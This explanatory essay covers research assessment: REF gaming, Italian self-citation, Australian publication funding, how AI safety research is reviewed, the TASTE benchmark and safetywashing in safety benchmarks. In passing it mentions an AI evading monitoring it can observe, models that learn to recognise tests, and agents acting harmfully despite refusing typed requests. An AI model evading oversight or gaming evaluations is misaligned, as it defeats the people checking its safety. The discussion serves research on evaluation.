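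Half the department can therefore still be absent from the submission. Cross, of the REF's steering group, defended the lack of a minimum as a way to reduce pressure on individuals, and it probably will help someone who has been ill or is writing a long book. But it also lets universities return to something like the selection of 1992, except that the absent staff still count towards the department's size. As a safeguard, each department must submit a statement explaining how its outputs represent its research.

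Hillman, HEPI's director, argues that frequent changes make the REF harder to game. He has a point, but honest universities have to adapt to the changes too. The final rules for REF 2029 appeared almost six years into the period they cover, so researchers had to choose projects without knowing exactly how their universities would use the results.

### Using journal rankings instead of reading

A mock review takes much less work if the reviewers look up the journal instead of reading the paper. The rules have discouraged this since at least 2001, when the funding bodies told panels to judge every publication on its merits. Arnold and colleagues report that this instruction added so much reading that some panel members began giving more weight to work that had already passed a rigorous journal review.

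Morgan-Thomas and Dudau compared REF 2021 scores with journal rankings for 13,973 business and management publications from 108 institutions. The two were strongly correlated, particularly for top journals, even though reviewers were not supposed to consider the journal. The correlation also held at universities that had signed a declaration against judging research by journal metrics.

This doesn't prove that the panel was looking at journals, since the best journals may simply publish the best papers. But if managers believe that a journal ranking predicts the grade, they will tell staff to publish in highly ranked journals, and the ranking will influence research even if no panel member uses it. Arnold and colleagues found evidence from economics and innovation studies that mainstream panels and managers' lists of approved journals together tended to drive out unconventional work.

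Morgan-Thomas and Dudau suggest saving time by relying less on peer review in fields with well-established rankings, such as business and economics. This would save a lot of reading if the rankings stayed as informative as they are now. But a ranking can predict grades well partly because it doesn't officially determine them. If funding openly depended on rankings, authors and editors would have even more reason to pursue high rankings.

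### Polishing impact case studies

Universities write their own impact case studies. If two universities have had equal influence, the one that collects better testimonials and tells a clearer story will probably get the higher grade. Universities spent about £55 million preparing their impact submissions for REF 2014, or almost £8,000 for each of the 6,975 case studies.

There is less evidence on how much good writing raises the grade, because panels see only one version of each case. But some cases include weak evidence of impact. Hillman notes with approval that several academics cited HEPI's own reports, and in one case a blog post, to demonstrate their impact in REF 2021. By itself, a think-tank report shows that somebody thought the research worth publishing for a wider audience, but not that any minister, school or hospital did anything differently.

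In 2014, universities had to link each case study to particular publications. Stern thought this excluded real influence that couldn't be traced to a single paper, such as years of expert advice to government, and recommended allowing links to a broader body of work. That would be fairer to advisers, but it would make flattering accounts harder to check. REF 2029 has also removed one of the panels' tests, that the underlying research be of at least two-star quality. But the smallest departments will need only one case study, which should reduce the pressure to exaggerate a minor success just to have a second.

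### When citations decide careers

Italian researchers had a much more direct incentive than British ones. After a 2010 reform, anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor needed national accreditation. In the sciences, candidates usually had to pass thresholds on two of three measures, which were their number of articles, their citations, and their h-index. (A researcher with an h-index of 10 has ten papers with at least ten citations each.) At first, a candidate for full professor had to exceed the median for existing full professors. Self-citations counted in both accreditation and the national assessment, so researchers could improve two of the three measures by citing themselves.

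*Using citation metrics as part of academic recruitment decisions*, by Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues, followed 886 Italian scientists in four fields from 2002 to 2014. Between 2011 and 2014, assistant professors' self-citations almost tripled in managerial engineering, a rise of only 0.85 per article. In psychiatry, they rose by 73%, or 1.88 per article. They did not rise significantly in applied economics, where accreditation did not depend on citations. This comparison is strong evidence that the citation thresholds for accreditation mattered, although it relies on only one unaffected field.

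Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021) studied far more people in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*. The 15,037 professors in their study cited themselves 1.74 times per publication in 2008–2012 and 2.00 times in 2013–2017. Some of that increase was innocent, since people who have written more papers have more of their own work to cite. After allowing for this, and for factors such as the number of co-authors and how specialised each professor was, Abramo and colleagues estimated an increase of 9.5%, or about one extra self-citation for every six papers.

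They also compared professors who had different amounts to gain.

| Position after the 2012 accreditation round | What more citations could still bring | Increase in self-citation |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant or associate professor without accreditation | Accreditation | 15.0% |
| Full professor | A seat on an accreditation committee | 9.9% |
| Assistant professor accredited as associate | Accreditation as full professor | 4.2% |
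| Associate professor accredited as full | Little | 3.3% |

The top and bottom rows are what we would expect if people were responding to the incentive. The middle two are the wrong way round, since an accredited assistant professor had more to gain than a full professor. The pattern may also have a statistical cause. Before 2012, the professors who later gained accreditation cited themselves more than the others, and those self-citations helped them gain it. People with unusually high figures in one period tend to have more ordinary ones in the next, so their increase would look small even if nobody had changed their behaviour on purpose.

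Abramo and colleagues had no foreign researchers to compare with, so part of the 9.5% could be a worldwide trend. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, compared countries by "inwardness", the percentage of a country's citations that come from the country itself. Their measure would also pick up citation clubs, whose members agree to cite each other.

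Italy's inwardness rose from 20.62% in 2000 to 30.73% in 2016. Until 2008 it grew at much the same pace as in other rich countries. Between 2008 and 2016 it rose by 8.29 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.98 for the 11 countries in the study, and Italy had the largest increase in 23 of 27 research areas. The acceleration began slightly before the new rules, but the rules could still explain it, because the measure assigns a citation to the year of the cited paper. A researcher who began citing their own 2009 and 2010 papers in 2012 would have raised the figures for 2009 and 2010.

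Abramo and colleagues object that this measure is crude. If an Italian and an American write a paper together, every later citation from the United States counts as an Italian self-citation. The data also cover people with no interest in accreditation, such as researchers in companies. These are fair criticisms of the size of the figure, but they don't readily explain why the trend changed in Italy in particular, especially since Baccini and colleagues found no unusual growth in its international collaboration.

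However, according to Abramo and colleagues, *The false myth of the rise in self-citations* (D'Antuono and Ciavarella, 2019) found no significant problem when it compared Italians on a list of the world's 100,000 most-cited scientists with those from other countries. But scientists on that list could pass the thresholds easily, and the temptation would have been greatest for people just below the thresholds.

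Even if the increase in self-citation was mostly deliberate, very few professors cheated blatantly. In Abramo and colleagues' data, 41.1% of professors did not increase their self-citation rate at all, and only 22 of 14,259 had an extreme increase. An agency looking for cheats would therefore have found hardly any, even though the average rate rose.

Seeber and colleagues recommend excluding self-citations from the count and giving less weight to repeated citations from the same author. This would reduce the benefit of self-citation but not eliminate it. Abramo and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that each self-citation leads to about three more citations from others within five years, presumably because it advertises the cited paper.

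### Paying by the paper

Australia's government used an even simpler number, a count of publications, which it added in 1995 to the formula that divided research money between universities. LabOnline's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can* reports that each new paper was worth between $761 and $1,061 over the next five years. That is a trivial sum for a university, but Butler (2003), in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas*, explains that many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, who had earned it.

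In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, Butler found that the country's share of papers in a major citation index had risen by 25% in a decade, with the strongest growth in weaker journals. Over the same period, Australia fell from sixth to tenth among 11 countries in citations per paper. Butler blamed a culture of evaluation that rewarded the number of papers with little regard for their quality. The case became a standard warning against tying research funding to the number of papers published.

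van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding*, repeated the analysis with longer data and rejected the conclusion. They found that Australian research had improved in quality as well as quantity. Butler replied that they had misunderstood the Australian context, and several other researchers joined the argument in the same journal.

Payments for publications can't have caused Australia's fall from sixth to tenth between 1988 and 1993, because the government didn't begin them until 1995. Universities may have seen the change coming, and Butler's explanation included the broader culture of evaluation as well as the payments.

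The two sides could also disagree about the policy even if they agreed about the papers. Suppose a country publishes 100 papers with an average of 10 citations, and then publishes 125 with an average of 9. Its total citations have risen from 1,000 to 1,125. Whether the policy succeeded depends on if the extra papers were useful findings that would otherwise have gone unpublished or slices of work that would have made one better paper. It is hard to tell these apart from citation counts. The claim that payment by volume increases volume looks much safer than the claim that it lowers quality.

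### Why have REF grades risen?

Bekhradnia and colleagues report that REF 2021 judged 41% of submissions world-leading, or four stars. That overall figure includes impact and environment, which usually get higher grades than outputs. In the official results, about 22% of outputs got four stars in 2014 and about 36% did in 2021. Comparing 22% with 41% would exaggerate the rise in output grades by about a third.

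An increase of 14 percentage points in seven years is still large, and the change in the rules could explain much of it. Suppose a department's ten researchers submitted four papers each in 2014, and nine of the 40 (22.5%) received four stars. In 2021, the same ten people would have had to submit only 25. If the department dropped 15 weaker papers and kept the nine best, its four-star share would rise to 36% even though its papers were no better.

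That can't be the whole explanation, because the number of four-star outputs also rose, from roughly 42,000 in 2014 to 67,000 in 2021. But universities submitted about 50% more people in 2021, so the number of four-star outputs per person hardly changed, going from about 0.84 to 0.88.

The people added in 2021 were probably weaker on average than those whom universities chose in 2014, since universities had left many of them out for that reason. If the two groups had been equally good, selection and numbers would explain nearly everything, so something else probably made up the difference. The best researchers could now submit a fifth paper, and two universities could both submit a paper by someone who had moved between them. Research may also have improved, or panels may have become more generous.

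The published results are not enough to tell the last two explanations apart. The funding bodies could check whether the standard has moved by having a panel regrade a few hundred outputs from an earlier assessment without telling the panel. To do this, they would have to keep the grades, which they currently destroy. They would also have to allow for reviewers knowing how the older papers had been received since.

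Rising grades create a funding problem even if researchers have earned them, because the budget doesn't rise to match. After the 2001 exercise, England's funding body found that the new grades would cost £200 million more than it had expected. According to Arnold and colleagues, it cut the funding for every grade below the top one and created a new category for departments that had reached the top twice. Later formulas have also concentrated the money on the highest grades. Each such change increases the reward for getting a paper over the top grade boundary, whatever the method.

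### Has it been worth the money?

The citation impact of British research was falling before the 1989 exercise and has risen since. Stern notes that Britain's share of the world's most-cited 1% of papers grew from 11% in 1996 to 16% in 2012. Universities told the funding bodies that the REF had raised quality, but most of the people who said so were managers, who use it as a management tool. In surveys, few individual academics thought the REF improved research or measured it well.

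Arnold and colleagues think assessment probably helped to reverse the decline, but they found no solid statistical evidence for this. Switzerland, the Netherlands and Denmark all had higher citation impact than Britain. Switzerland had no performance-based funding system of this kind, the Netherlands assessed research without attaching money to the results, and Denmark distributed only 10% of universities' core research funding by performance. Sandström and Van den Besselaar calculate that total funding explains nearly 70% of the differences between countries in highly cited research, leaving about 30% for everything else, including assessment.

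The cost is easier to measure, and it has grown a great deal. The 1989 exercise cost about £4.1 million, or 0.3% of the money it distributed. Stern gives £66 million for 2008 and £246 million for 2014, and REF 2021 cost £471 million. These estimates used different methods, and it is hard to separate REF work from management that universities would have done anyway. Still, the cost nearly doubled after a review meant to reduce it. If the results of REF 2021 guide about £2 billion a year for eight years, the exercise cost about 3% of that money. This is a smaller share than for the research councils' grant competitions, which can cost up to 6%.

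Most of the money spent on assessment goes on preparation. In 2014, universities bore 86% of the total cost, while the panels' time accounted for about 8%. Persuading universities to stop holding practice assessments would therefore have saved much more than replacing every reviewer with software.

Australia and New Zealand have given up their national research assessments. In 2022, Australia's education minister stopped preparations for the next round of Excellence in Research for Australia, citing the workload for universities, and an independent review in 2023 recommended ending it for good. New Zealand called off its 2026 round in 2024, while advisers reviewed how the country funds universities and science. The Australian minister had asked for a less demanding assessment based on data, but the review advised against that too, because metrics can be biased or misleading when no expert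 interprets them.

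## Who judges AI safety research, and do the experts agree?

An AI safety researcher's prospects depend on separate yes-or-no decisions by funders, companies and others, each with its own standards. The field has no equivalent of England's funding formula.

| Who decides | What they usually judge | What the decision controls |
|---|---|---|
| Private donors | Proposals and the people behind them | Salaries and computing budgets outside the AI companies |
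| AI companies | Their own staff's projects and drafts | Access to the company's models, and whether a result becomes public |
| Fellowship programmes | Applicants, and project ideas from mentors | Who enters the field and what they first work on |
| Machine-learning conferences | Finished papers | Credentials that universities and employers recognise |
| Online forums | Posts | Which ideas other researchers read and discuss |
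| The Alignment Journal | Finished papers, mostly theoretical | A formal record that experts have checked the work |

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that US federal agencies have little interest in funding this research, so most organisations in the field turn to donors. The best-known donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. If a donor this large undervalues a topic, there may be nobody left working on it, whereas a department loses only a few units when a REF reviewer makes the same mistake.

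AI companies decide which of their own results the public sees. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through drafts, and that most of their comments were about how the work would look rather than its rigour. Researchers who don't expect to get their results past such a review may never start the project.

Fellowships control entry to the field. Applications to MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, have grown about twentyfold in three years. The Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, also limits membership to people who have earned the trust of existing members, and working on AI alignment for a living isn't enough to qualify. Anyone can post on LessWrong itself, where many safety researchers publish first.

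A rejected applicant can't count on assessment errors cancelling out, as a large department in the REF sometimes can. Applying elsewhere helps only if the next funder or programme makes different mistakes.

### Is the field too insular?

The next funder may well make the same mistakes, because many of these people know each other. Transformer describes funders, researchers and company staff who work in the same few buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area and often live together or date. It argues that such a community can mistake groupthink for truth. Its members may share a bias, in the sense used in the first section.

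Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has made a complaint of this kind about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network computes internally. He called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Academics who study language have complained that newcomers keep rediscovering existing methods. Hendrycks's complaint is hard to settle because it concerns what is worth studying. It is easier to check whether a method already existed, and an outside reviewer who knew the older work could have prevented the duplication.

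The usual defence is that outside review takes too long. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". The 2021 round of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, took four months from submission to decision, as long as a whole research project in Anthropic's fellowship programme.

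This is a good reason to release a result before it is reviewed, but a weaker reason to skip review altogether, because a researcher can post a paper online immediately and get it reviewed afterwards. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed three other reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing at academic venues: they were too busy, they didn't know how to write such papers, and everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

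Academics have blind spots too. Krueger says that until recently most of them dismissed the field as "very fringe". A reviewer who doesn't take the field seriously won't be much help in judging the details of its research.

Researchers on the forums have argued about whether reviewing each other's work would do any better. *Review AI Alignment posts* asked them to assess the best posts of 2021. One sceptic replied that reviewers would need better judgement than the authors, and would probably repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing at all instead of examining it. Another commenter answered that reviewers only need to make different mistakes from authors, not fewer. The sceptic accepted this but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much.

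### Paying for reviews

The Alignment Journal aims to provide formal review without the usual delays. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced on 22 October 2026 that it was open for submissions. It pays its reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews, and publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper, so readers learn what weaknesses the reviewers saw in the papers they accepted.

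In April 2026, the founders of the Alignment Journal expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review. One possible scale was $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with another $100 for each week before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the summary. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, two weeks early and with the summary, would earn $1,500. The founders noted that, among other problems, editors might favour their friends and reviewers might suspect that the payment depends on whether they liked the paper. They said they would change or drop the payments if they saw such effects.

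The Alignment Journal's three main criteria, correctness, insight and value, resemble the REF's rigour, originality and significance. But the journal defines value as being "the most valuable thing to read now for at least some alignment researchers". A paper that half the field considers pointless could meet that standard, whereas a REF panel has to settle on one grade. A pooled fund for AI safety is paying for the journal's first year, so the journal is less independent of the field's donors than a university press would be.

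The journal also covers only part of the field. Its editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared, and they will normally decline benchmarks and datasets without sending them for review. They would probably have declined the best available evidence on whether AI safety experts agree with each other, because it is a benchmark.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

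In *TASTE*, published in August 2026 as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Baig, Joren and Benton set out to test whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. The only answers they could check the models against were experts' opinions, so they measured how well the experts agreed.

They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the programme. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have inspired them, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. After filtering, 45 questions remained with three proposals each, or 135 in all. A typical question was whether an AI system that can observe its own monitoring, for instance through small delays in the responses, becomes better at evading it.

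Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, 3 the level of a research fellow, and 5 the level of a full-time safety researcher. Four people scored each proposal, working alone and spending about six minutes on it. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores.

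When a researcher had scored two proposals differently, Baig and colleagues checked whether the members of the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion, preferred the same one. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

To compare this with the reliabilities in earlier sections, suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that one reviewer's score has a reliability of *r*. Two reviewers will then prefer the same proposal with probability

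1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where the arcsine is in radians. A single NIH reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.34 in the data of Erosheva and colleagues, so two NIH reviewers would agree on about 61% of pairs. Running the formula backwards gives a rough reliability for each stage of TASTE.

| Judgements compared with those of the other pair | Agreement | Implied reliability |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 0.09 |
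| All, after discussion | 49% | about 0 |
| Strongly confident, before discussion | 59% | 0.28 |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% | 0.54 |
| Strongly confident, after discussion, proposals answering different questions | 64% | 0.43 |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. It helped only when the researcher reported strong confidence afterwards, which happened in about a fifth of the comparisons. Agreement after discussion was 46% when confidence was weak and 42% when it was medium. A funder also has to decide cases its reviewers are unsure about, so for most purposes the 53% is more relevant than the 68%.

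The 53% figure is a poor guide to how much the field agrees in general, partly because the proposals had already been heavily filtered. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 for each question, and automated graders and a curating agent reduced these to three, partly by their similarity to proposals from Anthropic's programme. Another step rewrote each remaining proposal ten times and kept the best version. As a result, 72% of all the scores were 2 or 3, and even accurate reviewers agree less often when proposals are close in quality. The researchers also had little time and sometimes reviewed proposals outside their specialism.

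### What the 77% describes

Agreement is higher in the benchmark itself, which includes only pairs in which a strongly confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues found 166 such pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs, about 1% of the 9,045 that 135 proposals can form. The other researchers agreed with the recorded preference 77% of the time.

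The two-point rule raises agreement without making the reviewers' judgements more reliable. If strongly confident reviewers have a reliability of 0.4 and their scores are spread like those in the full dataset, they will agree on about 63% of all pairs but about 76% of the pairs that one of them scored two or more points apart. The actual results were very close to this, so the 77% probably reflects a reliability of around 0.4, much the same as for the physics reviewers at *SciPost* and the economists at The Unjournal. This estimate applies only to judgements in which the researcher felt sure.

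Even this estimate depends on very few people. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences, and three supplied 79. When Baig and colleagues varied which pairs they dropped to enforce the ten-appearance limit, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%. They justified their filters by showing that agreement rose in the same data, so part of the gain may be luck. Four of the researchers rated proposals for another 24 questions, produced in a slightly different way, and agreed much less. Baig and colleagues took this as a sign of poor data and left those ratings out. Excluding them is reasonable when building a benchmark, but it makes the benchmark a worse guide to how much experts agree.

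But the method could also understate agreement. Most of the pairs combine answers to different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both proposals. In those cases, Baig and colleagues compared one person's score for the first proposal with a score for the second that may have come from someone else, so a difference in severity could look like a difference in preference. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both.

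None of this can reveal a shared bias, which is a real possibility. All ten researchers came from MATS or from Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley. The original proposals came from staff at Anthropic, the non-profit Redwood Research and the British government's AI Security Institute.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 6% both had found the text confusing. In 9%, one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 5% it was unclear how far the proposals answered the question. Together these make up 37% of the disagreements, and more care or time could have removed most of them.

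Another 44% of the disagreements were more fundamental. In 23% of cases, the researchers disagreed about factual questions, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations or how future AI systems would behave. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. The remaining 19% had other causes.

In one discussion, a researcher preferred a simple project that would check whether methods for getting past a model's safeguards leave detectable traces, because she thought it was the natural first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred a different proposal. Although they understood each other, neither changed their ranking.

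If discussion helps mainly by correcting mistakes, it should work better than averaging, since the average of a correct reading and a misreading is still partly wrong. Among the strongly confident judgements, discussion produced 68% agreement with the other pair, while averaging the two partners' original scores produced 57%. This offers some support, but the 57% comes from only 44 comparisons, so the difference could easily be chance.

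### Models and the same proposals

The best of the 19 AI models in the study, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the recorded preferences on 60% of the benchmark's pairs. The others scored between about 41% and the high fifties. With so few pairs, each result is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so only Fable 5 did detectably better than guessing. As with the REF grades, a model could match the recorded preferences more often than people agree with each other. On the same assumptions as before, a judge who knew the real quality of every proposal would match about 90% of them.

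Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs that answered different questions, which implies that it did much worse than chance on the 18 that answered the same one. Baig and colleagues found that models overrated proposals that answered the question closely, although both the models and the researchers were instructed to judge the idea itself. Hiding the question improved the models' results on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. This bias might be easy to fix, and a model without it could come fairly close to the human figure.

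Baig and colleagues also ran a small trial in a real selection process. In December 2025, they entered two model-written proposals, picked from 40 candidates, in the first round of selection for Anthropic's next group of fellows, without telling the people choosing. The two ranked 37th and last of the 74 proposals in the round, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. The 37th place may mean that models can write respectable proposals, or that people who have at most half an hour for each proposal can't distinguish good ones from plausible ones. Baig and colleagues think both are partly true.

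### Do experts agree about arguments?

Much AI safety research consists of arguments about systems that don't exist yet. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, started from the idea that people who disagree about a philosophical conclusion may still agree about whether an objection to it is good. They collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects including AI safety, ethics and decision theory, and rated each from 0 to 1 overall and for qualities such as clarity, correctness and strength.

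One text contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what she believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the "ought" is hidden in the claim that all her beliefs are true, and the same three raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

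To measure agreement more systematically, four people rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. On a weighted measure from 0 to 1, each person's ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 after it. The ratings of GPT-5, the best model tested, differed from that average by 0.17. The raters resolved almost all their large disagreements, including one about an objection to a conclusion that some of them accepted and others rejected. The three that remained concerned what a text meant, how convincing a thought experiment was, and whether a text had already taken an objection into account.

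This result is more encouraging than the one from TASTE, but the task was easier. The raters had a detailed rubric, some of the critiques were obviously bad, and nobody had to predict how an experiment would turn out. The raters also discussed each critique as a group for eight or nine minutes, while the pairs in TASTE spent about four minutes on each proposal. But they were a small group of collaborators, and each person's ratings counted toward the final average, which makes the gaps between the two look smaller. People with different philosophical training might not have agreed with them.

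Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and nobody else rated more than 211. Other researchers are using the ratings as an answer key. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) scored models by how closely they matched one reference rater on 747 critiques. A model loses marks whenever its rating differs from that person's, even if the model is right.

### From proposals to finished papers

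Unlike a proposal, a finished paper has results, which might settle some of the 23% of disagreements in TASTE that concerned expectations about facts, such as whether a technique will work. Reviewers of a paper can also check its proofs, data and code, but they have more to disagree about, such as whether the analysis was sound and the conclusions follow from it. So TASTE is most relevant to funders and fellowship programmes, which judge plans, and much less relevant to conferences or to a REF-like assessment of finished work.

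Nobody appears to have measured how much experts agree on the quality of finished AI safety papers. The closest evidence comes from machine-learning conferences, which publish some of them. In 2014, NeurIPS had two separate committees review 166 of the papers it received, and they reached different decisions on 43, or 25.9%. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment as the conference's chairs, attributed the inconsistency to the subjectivity of reviewers' assessments.

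Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, after the number of submissions had grown more than fivefold. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%, and one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%, so Cohen's kappa was 1 − 23.0/35.1, or about 0.34, compared with 0.31 in 2014. Both values are low for whole committees, each with several reviewers and a chair.

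Some of those papers could reasonably have been accepted or rejected. The chairs had marked which decisions they considered borderline, and when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted near misses as agreement, the committees disagreed on only 16%. The choice of the best papers was far more arbitrary. One committee chose 29 for special presentations and the other chose 25, with only three in common. Random choice would have produced an overlap of about one. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. That is a problem for any funder that pays mainly for the best work.

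Repeating such an experiment is expensive, so Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, tried to estimate the same thing from public data on 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference, between 2017 and 2025. Huang used the scores to separate differences in paper quality from differences between reviewers, then simulated two committees for each paper. Quality explained 38% to 58% of the variation in scores, depending on the year, and the simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of decisions.

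The true figure is probably higher. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, excluding withdrawn papers, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, but the real committees had 26.6%. The gap is partly because the public scores date from after the reviewers had read each other's opinions, and Huang's method treats the resulting convergence as evidence about the paper. Kargaran and colleagues, in a 2025 study Huang cites, found that disagreement at ICLR falls by roughly a tenth after authors reply to the reviews.

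Annual submissions to ICLR grew about 24-fold over the period, but Huang found no clear trend in how arbitrary the decisions were, so the conferences seem to have been about as inconsistent when they were small. With the number of reviewers held at two, disagreement rose by 0.62 percentage points a year, but about two-thirds of that rise came from a change in which papers authors withdrew.

The Alignment Journal could find out whether AI safety papers are any different by sending some of its submissions to two independent sets of reviewers. Doing this for 100 papers would measure the rate of agreement to within about nine percentage points. The journal's founders considered about $3,000 a paper reasonable to spend on reviewers, so the second set of reviews would cost about $300,000. By their estimate of research costs, that would pay for producing two to six papers.

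## Do AI safety benchmarks measure safety?

Anyone who runs the same model on the same questions should get about the same benchmark score, so the score doesn't depend on which reviewers read a paper. For this reason, AI safety researchers often use a benchmark to show that a method works. They test a model before and after applying the method, and if the score rises, they count the method as progress.

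Suppose a benchmark contains 200 harmful requests. A model refuses 140 of them, and after a new kind of training it refuses 160, so its score rises from 70% to 80%. Anyone who concludes from this that the training was good safety research makes five assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|
| The scoring is accurate | The grader, often another language model, mistakes a polite but dangerous answer for a refusal |
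| The gain is not luck | With only 200 requests, the real gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 18 points |
| The model refused because the requests were harmful | It now refuses anything that mentions chemicals, or it has learned to recognise the test |
| It will behave the same way elsewhere | It refuses typed requests but does harmful things when it works as an agent with access to email |
| The method deserves the credit | The training made the model more capable in general, and more capable models score higher anyway |

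More questions would reduce the role of luck, but they would do nothing about the other four problems.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic check of whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They use "safetywashing" to mean passing off ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. For example, a company could train a larger model, get higher safety scores, and advertise the result as safety research.

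They first needed a single number for how capable each model was. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language, and rescaled each test so that the average model scored 0 and the standard deviation was 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

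where each z is the model's rescaled score on one test and each w is that test's weight. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation across the 12 tests. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models in the study, scored 4.85, while the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. They reversed some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other.

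| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| BBQ, answer stated in the text | Answering correctly despite stereotypes | 0.77 |
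| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not preferring stereotyped sentences | 0.29 |
| BBQ, answer not stated | Not guessing from stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |

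The first six benchmarks correlate with the capability score more strongly than capability tests typically do with each other. On the benchmarks at the bottom of the table, more capable models did worse. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but ETHICS tests whether a model knows what people consider wrong, while MACHIAVELLI tests how it behaves. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of knowledge may generally correlate with capability more strongly than tests of behaviour, but advise measuring the correlation every time instead of relying on this distinction.

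The two halves of BBQ show how easily people can misuse a benchmark. In one half, the text doesn't identify which of two people did something, so a model that picks the one who fits a stereotype shows bias. In the other half, the text identifies the person, so the questions mostly test reading comprehension. BBQ's creators included this second half for comparison, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported higher scores on it as evidence of safety.

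The correlations are imprecise because they come from at most 26 models. Even if those models were independent, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8 for Chatbot Arena, and from slightly below zero to above 0.6 for Discrim-Eval. The uncertainty is larger still because many of the models belong to the same families. This matters little for QuALITY and ETHICS, whose correlations are very high, but the data can't support fine distinctions in the middle of the table.

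### Comparing models and comparing methods

A score can be useful for comparing methods even if it is useless for comparing models. Ren and colleagues show this with calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Among chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with only 0.20 for a measure that isolates calibration.

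The reason is easiest to see in a simplified version that looks only at a model's confidence in its chosen answer:

| Model | Correct answers | Stated confidence | Gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak but well calibrated | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0.240 |
| Strong but overconfident | 90% | 99% | 9 points | 0.098 |
| The strong model after calibration training | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 0.090 |

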